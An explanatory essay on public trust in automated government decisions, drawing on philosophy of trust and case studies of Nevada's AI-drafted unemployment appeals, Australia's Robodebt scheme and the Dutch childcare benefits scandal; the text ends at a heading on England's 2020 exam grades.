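# Public trust in automated decision-making and the demand for human decision-makers

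## What automated decisions are and what people object to

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make or shape decisions about people. Government agencies use it to grant or refuse benefits, and employers, insurers and courts use it too. The practice is older than the current interest in artificial intelligence. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the law professor Danielle Citron described how computers in American government had gone from helping officials apply rules to being the primary decision-makers. Her examples included systems that cut off food stamps and Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes) or picked out parents who supposedly owed child support.

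Many people dislike automated decisions, and in surveys large majorities say they want a human to decide. It is less clear exactly what they dislike, partly because the term "automated decision" covers arrangements that have little in common.

An automated decision is a decision about a person in which software determines the outcome, whether or not a human signs it. The person is the decision subject. The agency, court or company that chose to use the system and acts on its output is the deploying institution. An official who reads the file and overrides the output has made the decision herself, but one who signs whatever appears on the screen has not. In The Nevada Independent's *Wrong answers, faster*, human resources consultant Bryan Driscoll points to lawsuits over health insurers' claims software in which, by his account, doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each denial. Most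 cases fall between these extremes, and an outsider often cannot tell where.

### When a person comes in

Public debate often treats three different arrangements as one. In the first, software decides alone, and no person looks at the case before the result takes effect. PYMNTS's *State Governments Turn to AI to Do the Grunt Work* (2026) reports that the Kansas labor department's new platform decides some matters this way, while staff concentrate on the cases that require judgement.

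In other systems, software recommends and a human decides. When Citron wrote, Florida's benefits system recommended whether an applicant was eligible, and a state worker finalised the recommendation. This is probably closer to the usual pattern in the United States. In *Administrative Law in the Automated State* (2021), the law professor Cary Coglianese surveyed agencies' use of machine learning and observed that human officials remained involved to some extent in most cases.

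In other systems, software decides and people can request human review, in which a person re-examines the automated decision and has the power to change it. In *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners*, the law professor Frank Pasquale (2025) accepts this arrangement for simple, low-stakes matters, such as a ticket for a driver filmed running a red light or an online application for a fishing licence. His condition is that the person can appeal to a human reasonably near in time and place. He also thinks such matters are rare in public administration.

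Getting a wrong result corrected can be slow. Pradhan, Liss and Wells (2026), in *Deloitte-run systems denied Medicaid to disabled people*, describe Marie Noon, a former bank manager in Michigan who qualified for Medicaid. The state denied her coverage in 2025 because of an error in its benefits system and took months to correct the mistake. Noon said she had wanted to give up several times.

Someone may object to software deciding alone but not to a recommendation that an official weighs properly, so it matters which arrangement a complaint is about. "Software decides" is shorthand for a process in which no person is involved at a certain point. Whether software itself ever makes a decision is a separate, contested question.

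### Three kinds of system

The oldest automated decision systems apply written rules. Programmers turn a statute or manual into a chain of conditions. For example, the program refuses a claim if the claimant's income exceeds a certain figure, and otherwise goes on to the next condition. The same facts always produce the same answer, which supporters of automation consider an advantage. Citron argues that programmers routinely change the substance of a rule when they put it into code, usually without meaning to, and that the altered rule then applies to everyone. She gives Colorado's benefits system as an example. Neither that system nor the one in Texas recorded the facts and law behind each step, which made errors hard to trace.

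Statistical scores work differently. Analysts fit a model to many past cases with known outcomes, relating the features of each case to its outcome, and use it to give every new case a number, often a probability. The institution then picks a cut-off to turn that number into a decision. Coglianese imagines a disability agency that draws data from electronic medical records and checks whether each claimant reaches a specified probability of qualifying. Such a cut-off produces wrong refusals even when the probabilities are accurate. Suppose that of every 100 claimants who score 0.64, exactly 64 qualify. An agency with a cut-off of 0.70 refuses all 100, and 64 of those refusals are wrong. If it lowers the cut-off to 0.60, it pays all 100, including 36 who do not qualify. Someone at the agency has to choose between these errors, because the choice cannot be calculated from the scores alone.

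Scores also vary in how well anyone can explain them. Coglianese notes that in a traditional statistical model, people select the variables and can show how much each one contributes. Machine-learning models find their own patterns in the data, and even their developers may struggle to explain why a claimant received a particular score.

Language models, the newest kind, generate text by predicting which words are likely to come next. For official work, engineers can connect the model to a database of statutes and earlier cases. The system looks up passages that seem relevant and gives them to the model along with the file, a technique known as retrieval-augmented generation. The model then drafts a decision in prose, with reasons, which looks more like an official's work than the result from a rule-based program or the number from a statistical model. A draft that reads smoothly can still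 cite a law that does not apply or state a fact that is not in the file.

### Nevada's unemployment appeals

Nevada has applied a system of this kind to unemployment benefits. A person who disagrees with a benefits decision can appeal to a referee, a state employee who holds a hearing, takes evidence and testimony from all sides, and issues a written decision within 30 days. The pandemic increased the backlog to more than 40,000 appeals. In August 2024, state officials approved a contract with Google for a tool to draft the referees' decisions.

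Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits* described the plan at the time, which formally left the decision to a human referee. A language model would analyse the hearing transcript and documents and recommend that the state approve, deny or modify the claim. The referee would sign and issue the decision if they agreed, or revise it if they disagreed, in which case the Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation (DETR) would investigate the discrepancy.

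Lawyers who represent claimants were doubtful from the start. Morgan Shah of Nevada Legal Services told Gizmodo that the state would save the time it hoped for only if the referees' review was "very cursory". Her colleague Elizabeth Carmona pointed out that a Nevada district court cannot substitute its own judgement for the referee's on questions of fact, so it may be unable to correct an invented fact that the referee misses.

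It is hard to establish what became of the plan. In May 2025 the department's chief information officer, Carl Stanfield, described the tool as already in use. He said in Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025) that the software took two minutes to propose a decision and the referee took another three to five to check it, and he credited the project with nearly clearing the backlog. Nevada DETR's *Transforming Public Service* (2025), the department's entry for a technology award, reported that turnaround times had fallen by up to 75 percent, which matches the fourfold speed-up in the Route Fifty article.

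Yet in March 2026 the tool was still weeks from release, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*. The department had been testing it on old appeals, and it had sometimes referred to the wrong Nevada law and failed to gather information from all the documents. The department's director, Christopher Sewell, said staff had fixed both faults, and that teaching the system to rule accurately was taking "a lot longer than we thought".

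These accounts conflict. The March 2026 account is more believable because the head of the agency concedes delays and errors in it, whereas the agency wrote the award entry to win a prize. The 2025 figures may have come from trials. The credit for reducing the backlog also looks doubtful, because Sewell had told Gizmodo in 2024, before any launch, that the backlog was already below 5,000. By September 2026 the department had begun using the tool, according to *Lawmakers propose oversight for state, local agencies using AI* (Lyle, 2026), but nobody had yet reviewed the cases in which the tool might have failed or staff might have deferred to it too readily.

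The contract required a success rate of 90 percent, with state workers judging whether each decision was correct, and the state wanted to do somewhat better. At exactly 90 percent, a thousand appeals would produce a hundred bad drafts for referees to catch. Referees would presumably catch more of them if they spent longer on each review. Stanfield put the review time at three to five minutes in 2025, while a spokesperson put it at ten to thirty minutes in 2026, plus five minutes for the draft. Since a referee working without the tool needs anywhere from ten minutes to several hours, the longer review would save a lot of time on complicated appeals but slow down the simplest ones. The shorter review saves time on almost all appeals, but it gives more reason to doubt whether the referee is deciding anything.

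People have described the same arrangement differently. Gizmodo described the model as making a recommendation, while The Nevada Independent's news report described it as issuing a ruling that needs a referee's sign-off. According to the subheading on Driscoll's column, a robot decides the reader's fate in five minutes. State senator Edgar Flores told Lyle that lawmakers wanted a human "ultimately" making these decisions, which the department says already happens. Flores also said that lawmakers had heard from people who lost their benefits and could not reach an actual person during the appeal. Having a referee sign the decision does not address this second complaint.

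### One refused claim, four versions

Suppose a state pays unemployment benefit only to people who earned at least $5,000 in the year before they lost their jobs. A claimant earned $4,800, and the state refuses her claim. The refusal could come about in four ways.

- **(a)** An official looks up her earnings, compares them with the $5,000 rule and refuses the claim. The official has no discretion to do otherwise.
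- **(b)** A program looks up her earnings, compares them with the same rule and refuses the claim.
- **(c)** A statistical model estimates from her records how likely it is that her claim is valid. The agency refuses every claim that scores below 0.70, and hers scores 0.64.
- **(d)** A language model reads her file and drafts a refusal with reasons. An official signs it.

Versions (b) and (c) are automated decisions. Version (d) is also automated if the official signs what the model wrote without making their own decision, and the claimant cannot tell from the letter whether that happened. Version (a) is not automated, although the official had no more room for judgement than the program in (b).

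Versions (a) and (b) always give the same result because they apply the same rule to the same facts, and the claimant is $200 short either way. So a person who accepts (a) but objects to (b) must be objecting to something other than the outcome, perhaps the way the state reached the refusal, whom the claimant can ask about it, or the fact that no person looked at her file.

The comparison between (a) and (b) assumes that the official and the program both apply the rule correctly, so that it isolates what automation itself changes. Citron's point about translation qualifies the comparison, because the rule may be coded wrongly. If a programmer codes the threshold as $5,500, the program will refuse people whom the official would have paid. The claimant's complaint is then that the state got the rule wrong, and she could make the same complaint about an official who misread the manual.

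Versions (c) and (d) do not guarantee this. In (c), the scoring system can reject a claimant who earned $6,000 if her records resemble those of people whose claims failed, and in (d), the language model can rely on the wrong statute. People who object to either version may be objecting to the outcome, and they may be right.

### Two readings of the objection

When people say that a human should decide, one thing they may mean is that institutions owe people a human decision. On this view, a person who gets a result from software has not received something she was owed, even if the result is correct. Driscoll's column comes close to this view when he writes that people in crisis should at least have a human being who is paying attention.

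On the other reading, the objection wrongly treats software as the decision-maker. Legislators wrote the earnings rule, and managers bought the system and chose the cut-off, so the real decision was theirs and the complaint should be directed at them. David Colborne, an IT manager and Nevada Independent columnist, makes a related argument about the same tool in *You're mad at policy, not AI*. He notes that federal unemployment regulations ran to 7,119 pages during the pandemic, and argues that while such rules remain, better software will only produce the same bad results sooner.

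The two readings differ on version (b). If institutions owe people a human decision, the claimant has lost something that the official in (a) would have given her. If people object only because they mistake software for an agent, she has lost nothing by the switch, and any complaint she has is about the $5,000 threshold and the people who set it.

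## The trust in institutions that people do not notice

The result was the same after a program replaced the official, so if the unemployment claimant lost anything, the loss must lie in her relationship with the agency. Before the agency automated anything, she depended on it to look up her earnings and apply the right rule, probably without thinking about it. Philosophers and sociologists disagree about whether this dependence counts as trust, and about whether a person can trust an agency or a program at all.

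### Trust and reliance

Much of the modern debate starts from *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), by the philosopher Annette Baier, which distinguishes trusting people from merely relying on them. Relying on someone means counting on how they will behave, whatever their reasons, while trusting them means counting on their goodwill. Immanuel Kant, for example, kept such regular habits that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had overslept one day, Baier writes, they might have felt disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because they were depending on his routine rather than on any concern he had for them.

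The usual test for telling trust from reliance is betrayal. A person can feel betrayed when someone she trusted fails her, but is disappointed when something she merely relied on fails. Baier first defines trusting someone as accepting that they could harm you through ill will or indifference, while not expecting them to.

People can keep relying on something after they stop trusting it. Baier imagines shoppers who learn that someone has poisoned food on the shelves of the local shop. They may have nowhere else to shop, so they keep buying there but count on security guards to frighten poisoners away. People who deal with government agencies are often in this position. A claimant who believes the benefits office is looking for reasons to refuse her still has to apply there, so her application is not evidence that she trusts it.

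Baier writes that people live in a climate of trust as they live in air, and notice it "only when it becomes scarce or polluted". People seldom decide to trust someone, and can do so without being aware of it. Trust is therefore awkward to study by asking people about it, because the question draws their attention to something they normally don't notice.

Besides goodwill, Baier's account of trust involves letting someone look after a thing one cares about and use their own judgement. Some friendly mail carriers in Greek villages and small Austrian towns used to tell her the news in her post as they handed it over. They were taking a liberty, but because they knew her plans, they also delivered her post to a new address without instructions.

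Baier took this further in her 1991 lectures, *Trust*, arguing that being trustworthy is more than "mechanical dependability". A man who gives his bank a standing order to send the same birthday flowers every year will never miss the birthday, but anyone who said they could trust him to remember it would be speaking ironically. She similarly thought that university administrators who respond to a budget crisis by cutting every department equally are usually avoiding their duty to think about what the university needs.

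If Baier is right, a claimant has nothing to trust in a rule-based program, because it applies the rule much as the standing order sends the flowers. But an official applying the $5,000 rule has no discretion over the result either, so the claimant loses nothing on that point when a program replaces the official. Any discretion the official had was in matters the rule did not cover. The official might have noticed that a month's wages were missing from the record and telephoned the claimant, as the mail carriers redirected the post.

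Some of Baier's examples also probably do not carry over to government offices. A relative who shows affection by formula seems thoughtless, but many people would call a tax office fair if it treated the same facts in the same way every time. They might prefer an office they can rely on to one whose judgement they have to trust.

### What makes someone worth trusting

People can trust someone who does not deserve it. The philosopher Karen Jones set out what deserving it involves, in a definition that Davis and Purves adopt in *Public Trust, Institutional Legitimacy, and the Use of Algorithms in Criminal Justice*. Person B is trustworthy towards person A in a domain D if and only if:

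- B is competent in D; and
- if A were counting on B in D, B would treat that fact as a compelling reason to do what A was counting on.

Jones calls this three-place trustworthiness because it relates B, A and D. A teacher can be trustworthy towards her students in marking philosophy essays without being trustworthy towards them in medicine, or towards anyone else.

The condition about motive excludes some people who behave well. Davis and Purves give the example of a teacher who marks impartially only because she is afraid of being caught marking unfairly. Her students receive fair marks, but she is not fully trustworthy, because she is not motivated by their dependence on her. A teacher who marks fairly because she is conscientious about her duties is more trustworthy, even if she feels no particular warmth towards the students.

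### Trusting a rope

Both accounts concern agents, meaning beings that can have motives, make commitments or respond to reasons. C. Thi Nguyen argues in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* that there is another form of trust, which people can also have towards objects.

One of Nguyen's examples is a climber's rope. A beginner halfway up a wall relies on the rope completely, but she may be unable to stop worrying even if she knows that modern ropes do not break in ordinary use. Nguyen describes how climbers train themselves out of this worry by repeatedly jumping off from just above their last anchor point until falling bores them. An experienced climber relies on the rope no more than the beginner does, but she has stopped thinking about whether it will hold. Nguyen makes the same point about the ground. People rely on it both on a pavement and in a muddy field full of gopher holes, but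 they test every step in the field and trust the ground only on the pavement, which they cross while thinking of other things.

He defines trusting X to do P as having an attitude of not questioning that X will do P. The trusting person is disposed both to accept straight away that X will do P and to deflect questions about whether she should accept it. Strong enough evidence can still overcome these dispositions. For example, an earthquake may end someone's trust in the pavement, although one uneven paving stone does not.

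Nguyen contrasts this attitude with distrust, which means actively questioning, and with non-trust, a term he takes from the philosopher Katherine Hawley. Non-trust is a neutral state in which a person may not be asking questions but would start as soon as they had a reason to.

Nguyen's best evidence comes from a car accident in which another driver lost control and hit him head-on. Afterward he relied on other drivers as much as before, and he reports that his opinion of their goodwill and responsiveness had not changed. But he could no longer put them out of his mind. An account of trust based on goodwill has trouble explaining this. The case is less of a problem for Jones, whose definition also requires competence, since losing control of a car is a failure of competence. Still, one accident should hardly change anyone's estimate of the average driver's competence, so Nguyen seems right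 that something besides his beliefs had changed.

He argues that people can feel betrayed by a rope because they stop questioning things in order to make them part of how they function, as they already do with their hands and memory. A person is annoyed if her bookshelf collapses but reacts much more sharply if her car's steering fails, because she had been using the car almost as an extension of herself.

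So people can trust software even though it has no goodwill. Nguyen follows his electronic calendar, and when he trusts a search engine, he lets the order of its results direct his attention. Skipping checks saves effort, but it is risky because a company can change how its search engine works without users noticing. In an agency that automates decisions, the staff are the people most likely to trust the software in this way. A Nevada appeals referee who signs each draft without reading the file has the unquestioning attitude towards the tool, while the claimant may not know that the tool exists.

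### The view that people can trust only agents

Many philosophers would say that Nguyen is describing reliance with a stronger feeling attached. Hawley holds that to trust someone is to believe they have made a commitment and to rely on them to keep it, and a rope makes no commitments. Nguyen also discusses Sanford Goldberg's view that when a person's phone fails, they hold its designers to account, so any sense of betrayal is really directed at the company.

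In *Trustworthy AI*, Slosser, Aasa and Olsen (2023) discuss automated decisions in public administration and similarly argue that trust depends on a relationship between humans that does not strictly carry over to machines. They also ask whether people who accept an official's discretion are trusting the decision-maker, the institution or those who made the rules. They point out that this uncertainty existed before any agency used AI.

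Nguyen replies to Goldberg that a climber with an old rope cares whether it will still hold after all its use, not what the manufacturer intended. He adds that people trust some systems, including those based on machine learning, that their makers no longer fully understand.

The reply works for the climber, who picked the rope and is using it, but less well for someone whose claim a program has refused. The agency, rather than the claimant, uses the program and has made it part of its own operations. If the claimant feels betrayed, the agency is the natural target of that feeling, whether or not software can count as an agent.

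Nguyen wants to add to the accounts of Baier and Jones, not replace them, so the dispute is partly about what the word "trust" should cover. The difference still matters in practice, because people lose the two kinds of trust in different ways. Someone who counted on an agency's goodwill loses her trust when she learns that the agency does not care about people like her. If she had simply stopped asking questions, anything that makes her start again can end her trust, even if nobody has done anything wrong.

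### Trusting a whole system

Sociologists have approached trust by asking how people live in societies too large and complicated for anyone to understand. Niklas Luhmann, who complained in *Familiarity, Confidence, Trust* (2000) that mainstream sociology had never taken up the topic, thought that trust helps by reducing complexity. Nobody can prepare for everything that might go wrong, so people who trust disregard bad outcomes and get on with their lives. Distrust also simplifies matters, because it leads people to treat bad outcomes as likely and guard against them. Ellis, Harper and Tucker (2013) explain in *The Dynamics of Impersonal Trust and Distrust in Surveillance Systems* that, on Luhmann's view, people can trust a system without expert knowledge or experience of it, because they assume that trusting it is normal and that everyone else does.

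Luhmann also distinguished trust from confidence. Someone who goes for a walk is confident that no car will leave the road and hit her, and she does not weigh that risk against staying at home. Someone who buys a used car knows that it may be a bad one and that she could have bought a new one, and she decides to trust the seller. If things go wrong, the walker blames other people, while the buyer partly blames herself for having trusted the seller.

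By this distinction, most dealings with government involve confidence rather than trust. A claimant cannot choose a different benefits agency, so she has no alternatives to weigh. An essay in The Hedgehog Review (2001) extends a similar distinction to professionals and disputes Baier's remark that she trusts her plumber. According to the essay, a patient who says she trusts her doctor really has confidence in the doctor's abilities, in the system that awarded the doctor's degree, and in the assumptions of American medicine.

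Anthony Giddens thought that Luhmann had tied trust too closely to conscious choice. For Giddens, trust is a type of confidence and is usually a continuous state. He wrote about trust in what he called abstract systems, which include money and the bodies of expert knowledge that shape everyday surroundings. A person who climbs the stairs at home depends on architects and builders whose work she could not check. Giddens argued that her faith is less in those people than in the knowledge they applied. Trust in a system rests on faith that principles one does not understand are correct, whereas trust in a person rests on faith in that person's honour or love.

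Giddens thought that people still mattered to this kind of trust. Abstract systems have access points, where a layperson meets a human representative of a system she cannot inspect. A doctor whom a patient sees regularly is an access point for the health service. The representative does what the sociologist Erving Goffman called facework, managing the impression she makes on the other person. A patient who cannot judge the pharmacology can still judge whether the doctor listens and seems competent.

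Ellis and colleagues took up these ideas in interviews with 31 people in and around London about surveillance, including security cameras and the data that companies and government collect online. These systems have very few access points, since hardly anyone meets the person behind the camera. The researchers argue that trust without such meetings is likely to be thin, and that a faceless system leaves room for suspicion and conspiracy theories. They also concluded that people's trust shifted with the situation, so a survey that measures a single level of trust would miss much of it. The group was small and much better educated than the general population. Surveillance is also an unusual case, because the people who run it may need to stay out of sight for it to work, whereas staff at a benefits office do not.

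An access point can matter even if it does not make a system more accurate. If the official who handled the unemployment claim was the only person from the agency the claimant ever met, replacing that official with a program removes the only part of the system the claimant could judge. That judgement may have been unreliable, since a reassuring official can work for a badly run agency.

### Whether an institution can deserve trust

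Karen Cook, Russell Hardin and Margaret Levi deny that citizens can reasonably trust institutions. As Davis and Purves reconstruct their argument, trusting an institution could only mean trusting the people in it, because an institution has no motives of its own. But citizens do not know those people, cannot monitor them and do not deal with them repeatedly, so they have no basis for judging their motives. Cook, Hardin and Levi argue that citizens instead need arrangements that align officials' interests with citizens' interests, as a substitute for trustworthiness.

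Davis and Purves reply that people talk all the time about trusting or distrusting the police, medicine or the media, and that a good theory should make sense of this if it can. They adapt Jones's definition to institutions, with courts and police forces in mind, and work through it in four steps.

Trust in an institution first requires that citizens depend on it for something. The state has a monopoly on the use of force within its borders, so people have no realistic alternative to depending on the police and courts for peace, security and justice. People can depend on an institution in this way without trusting it.

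The institution must also be competent, which Davis and Purves take to mean more than having competent staff. Their example is the Rampart scandal in the Los Angeles Police Department, which implicated as many as 70 officers in crimes that included stealing and selling cocaine from evidence lockers. The department's own inquiry, published in 2000, found that it did not supervise officers well enough to make them follow its policies. Davis and Purves conclude that the department itself had failed, not just some of its officers. They add that its weak supervision would have made it less competent even if no officer had taken advantage of it.

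Jones's condition about motive is the hardest to adapt, since it is unclear whether an institution can treat anything as a reason. Davis and Purves replace it with responsiveness by design. An institution meets this condition if people have successfully designed its procedures and incentives so that its representatives satisfactorily do what citizens are counting on them to do. A police department can move closer to this standard by setting up an internal affairs division that reliably finds misconduct, and a city can go further by making that division independent of the department, even if no officer becomes a better person.

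Finally, the institution must give people adequate reason to believe that it is competent and responsive. Jones calls someone who can and does signal this "richly trustworthy". A teacher who writes useful comments on essays shows her students that their marks do not depend on her mood. Davis and Purves ask the same of institutions, which is mainly why they worry about algorithms that outsiders cannot examine. A police force with unbiased software still does not meet this standard if it cannot show citizens that the software is unbiased.

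Davis and Purves disagree with Cook, Hardin and Levi less than it first appears. Internal affairs divisions, audits and penalties are the sort of devices that Cook, Hardin and Levi recommend in place of trustworthiness. Davis and Purves count the same devices as part of what makes an institution trustworthy, and are willing to call the result "quasi-trustworthiness" if a reader objects to the word "trustworthiness".

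Unlike Jones's test, theirs does not require people to act from the right motive. The teacher who marks fairly out of fear fails Jones's test, but a police force whose officers behave well out of fear of internal affairs can pass theirs. This loss seems acceptable, because citizens have little way of finding out what motivates thousands of officials but can find out whether a department investigates complaints.

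The adapted definition also does not require a human to make any particular decision, and an agency could fail to meet it even if humans made every decision. A benefits agency that uses a program could meet it if the program is accurate, the agency has procedures for finding and correcting mistakes, and claimants have good evidence of both.

### Trusting an algorithm through the institutions around it

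Dowding and Taylor (2024), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making, Agency Costs, and Institution-Based Trust*, reach a related conclusion using principal-agent theory, the part of economics that studies what happens when one person (the principal) hands a task to another (the agent) who knows more about it. A driver cannot watch everything her mechanic does, and if she could, she might as well repair the car herself. Dowding and Taylor treat a person who uses an algorithm as a principal in the same position. Although an algorithm is not selfish like a dishonest mechanic, it can still optimise for something other than what the user wants, and she may be unable to tell.

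Dyadic trust, which develops between two parties through aligned incentives or repeated dealings, differs from institution-based trust. Someone who buys a coffee from a stranger does not need to investigate the barista. The customer relies mostly on food safety standards, fair trading laws and competition from other cafés, without noticing them. Passengers trust airlines in the same way, with much more at stake.

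A passenger does not understand the aircraft, but experts do, and regulators can draw on what they know. With a complex machine-learning model, there may be no experts who understand it. Dowding and Taylor respond that trust depends more on evaluation than on explanation, and they base their approach on audit studies. In a well-known audit study, researchers sent American employers identical fictional résumés under different names, and applicants with stereotypically white-sounding names were 50 percent more likely to get an interview. The researchers did not need to know how any employer reached its decisions. Auditors can test an algorithm in the same way, by changing one feature of the input and comparing the outputs.

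Dowding and Taylor limit their argument to people who have some say in whether or how they use an algorithm, and set aside those harmed by one that somebody else chose. Most people subject to automated decisions are in the second group, and much of the proposed remedy is unavailable to them. Competition and consumer reviews help customers who can switch to another product, but an unemployed person cannot take her benefit claim to a different government. Independent auditing would still help her, as would rules that force institutions to disclose how well their systems perform. These measures would also help an agency meet Davis and Purves's requirement of evidence, since a claimant can understand a published error rate without understanding the model.

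### A citizen who has never thought about the tax office

Suppose an employer deducts income tax from a woman's wages every month. She has never had a dispute with the tax office or wondered whether it does its job. Does she trust it, rely on it, or neither?

She relies on the office, because she spends her take-home pay on the assumption that it has recorded her tax correctly and would lose money if it had not. Whether she also trusts it depends on whose account of trust one accepts. Luhmann would say that she has confidence rather than trust, because she has considered no alternative. Giddens would say that her settled faith in a system she does not understand can be trust. Cook, Hardin and Levi would say that she cannot reasonably trust the office, because she knows nothing about the people who work there.

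Baier's account allows for trust here, because she thinks that trust can be unconscious and that people can trust "artificial" persons such as firms and nations. The betrayal test gives a less clear answer. If a clerk mistyped a figure and the office billed the woman $900 that she did not owe, she would probably be annoyed. If she then learned that managers had known about such errors for a year and kept sending the bills because most people paid them, she would probably be much angrier, and she might well say that the office had betrayed her. This suggests that she had been counting on correct arithmetic and also on a minimal sort of goodwill, namely that the people in charge would not knowingly take money she did not owe.

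But her anger might only show that she believes the office wronged her, and people are often indignant at strangers they never trusted. Nguyen says that if his university's payroll staff failed him, he might be furious but would not feel betrayed, and that it is unnatural to say a distant bureaucrat handling a visa application betrayed someone. He reserves the word for people and things close to us. If he is right, the betrayal test works badly for institutions, and the woman's reaction to the bills does not show whether she had trusted the office.

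Nguyen's definition offers a more useful test, because it does not require waiting for the office to fail her. Suppose a neighbour tells her about receiving a wrong tax bill. If she shrugs this off and keeps ignoring her own statements, she was disposed to deflect questions about the office, and so she trusted it. If she instead goes home to check her records, she was in the neutral state of non-trust, and the question had never come up. Her years of not thinking about the office are consistent with either. An agency therefore cannot assume that the public trusts it just because few people have complained.

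She seems both to rely on the office and to have background trust in it, meaning that she depends on it without asking whether it will do its job. This doesn't settle how easily she would start asking, or whether the office deserves her trust. She could have the same attitude towards a well-audited office or one supervised as weakly as the Los Angeles police. If the office replaced its clerks with a program and told nobody, her attitude would stay the same, because she had no opinion of the clerks. A letter announcing the change could unsettle her, even if the program made fewer mistakes, because it would give her a reason to ask whether the office will do its job.

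## How automation makes people question an institution

Even a letter about new software can make people doubt a tax office. Automation can also change how an institution deals with people, in ways that give them better reasons to question it.

It can remove the person they used to meet, whom Giddens would call their access point to the agency.

Automation also forces an institution to write down what its staff used to do informally. Programmers cannot code an instruction to be sensible about irregular earnings, so somebody has to pick a formula, and a lawyer or journalist who obtains it can compare it with the law. Software that misapplies a rule also does so in the same way in every such case, so thousands of people discover that they have the same complaint, whereas the people affected by one clerk's misunderstanding will probably never hear of each other.

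Some of the resulting distrust is deserved, but the law professor Malcolm Langford warns in *Taming the Digital Leviathan* (2020) against comparing automated government with a romantic picture of human government. Bureaucracies were systems of rules long before they had computers, and officials' reasoning has always been partly hidden and affected by bias, laziness and error. A useful question for each case below is therefore whether a human official applying the same rule would have prevented the harm.

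### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used an automated system known as Robodebt to recover welfare payments it believed it had overpaid. Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight. The Department of Human Services compared the income people had declared with the income their employers had reported to the tax office, which often covered a whole year. If the figures differed, the system sent the person a request to explain the difference online. If the person did not respond or could not explain it, the system divided the employer's figure evenly across the fortnights and treated the result as the person's real fortnightly income.

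Suppose a student earns A$13,000 in the first half of the tax year, then stops working and claims benefits for the remaining 13 fortnights, correctly declaring no income. Her earnings average A$500 a fortnight over the whole year. The robodebt system would count that average as undeclared income for every fortnight she was on benefits, and would demand money back although she had received what the law allowed. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the later inquiry, points out in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that students were particularly likely to have uneven earnings because the academic and tax years do not coincide.

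The Australian government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected roughly A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to Federal Court judge Jonathan Beach (2026) in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*. He approved A$475 million in compensation, on top of earlier refunds and a 2021 settlement.

Officials in the department devised the scheme, and ministers approved it. The Royal Commission's overview chapter, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), sets out the history. In 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, warned that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. In February 2015, the minister for social services, Scott Morrison, agreed to develop the idea on the basis of a document stating that the law would have to change. The proposal that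 reached the cabinet a few weeks later did not mention averaging and stated that no legislation was needed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one senior official had intentionally misled colleagues during the drafting of the proposal, and that another had intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared four other people, including Morrison, of corrupt conduct.

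Before Robodebt, compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. They checked the file, contacted the person and, if that did not settle the matter, asked the employer for details. Robodebt was meant to save money by avoiding this work. Its designers deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so people would have to respond online, and told compliance officers to send callers back to the website. People had to account for earnings from up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months.

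Officials had used averaging before Robodebt, but only in limited circumstances, and often after the person agreed that it matched what they had earned. Robodebt made it the default for anyone who did not supply better information. In September 2016 the department went from a trial with about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 letters a week, and by Christmas newspapers were reporting many cases of people with demonstrably wrong debts. The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare organisations, wrote to the minister in December and identified averaging as a source of the errors.

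Yet the scheme lasted another three years. Outsiders can question an institution's written rule only if they can read it, and the debt notices did not explain how the department had calculated the debts. Some people appealed to a tribunal, and several members ruled that averaging income could not by itself prove a debt. The tribunal did not publish those decisions, and the department corrected the individual cases but kept averaging everyone else's income. The *Report* of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommends that agencies make their business rules and algorithms available to independent experts.

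The manual version of Robodebt that the department ran in 2015 is unusually direct evidence that human officials would not have prevented these errors. Services Australia, the department's successor, lists it as one of the scheme's versions. Staff handled the cases, but still relied on the tax data to raise a debt when a person did not respond. An official who divides an annual income of A$13,000 by 26 to estimate fortnightly income gets the same wrong answer as a computer. *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (Toby Murray, Cheong and Paterson, 2023) locates the fault in the method, which was flawed and illegal however the department carried it out.

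The Royal Commission concluded that "removing the human element" was a key factor in the harm Robodebt caused, according to a passage quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*. The rule itself was bad, but officials working by hand could not have pursued anything like 20,000 people a week, so it would have hurt fewer of them. Compliance officers in earlier years also telephoned people and asked employers for information. But we can't assume that staff would have refused to use income averaging. Monash Lens' *Automation, uncertainty, and the Robodebt scheme* points out that many people recognised the scheme's flaws and still did not challenge what it produced.

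### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, officials were involved throughout, and the harm to individual families was often worse. The Dutch tax administration pays parents an allowance towards childcare, usually in advance, and parents pay part of the cost themselves. From 2013 it used a statistical model to score applications for the risk of error or fraud, and one of the inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The model sent the highest-scoring applications to an official for review and did not refuse any itself. The official did not learn why the model had picked them.

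The main cause of families' ruin was a rule about repayment. If a parent could not prove that she had paid her own share in full, the administration reclaimed the entire allowance. A mother who had received €10,000 could have to repay all of it because she could not account for €200 of her own contribution. The administration had adopted this interpretation of a strict law, and the country's highest administrative court upheld it for years, until October 2019. Fraud teams also stopped payments to whole groups of parents because they suspected the childcare agency those parents used.

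Early official estimates put the number of wronged parents at about 26,000, and the compensation scheme has since recognised more than 40,000. Many said nobody would tell them what they had done wrong. Some finally obtained their files, but officials had blacked out page after page.

A Dutch parliamentary committee reported in December 2020 that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and it blamed the tax administration, ministers, parliament and the administrative courts. The government resigned the following month. The Dutch data protection authority separately found that the tax administration's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory.

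Human officials applied the repayment rule and judges approved, so having a human apply it would not have prevented the harm. The software mattered more in determining whom the administration suspected. Without the model, officials would have needed some other reason to open a file. They might have chosen more fairly, or less fairly, since the authority found that staff had also used nationality in their own fraud investigations. Investigators could examine a list of the model's inputs, but they would have had no such record of an official's private suspicion of foreign surnames.

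### England's 2020 exam grades

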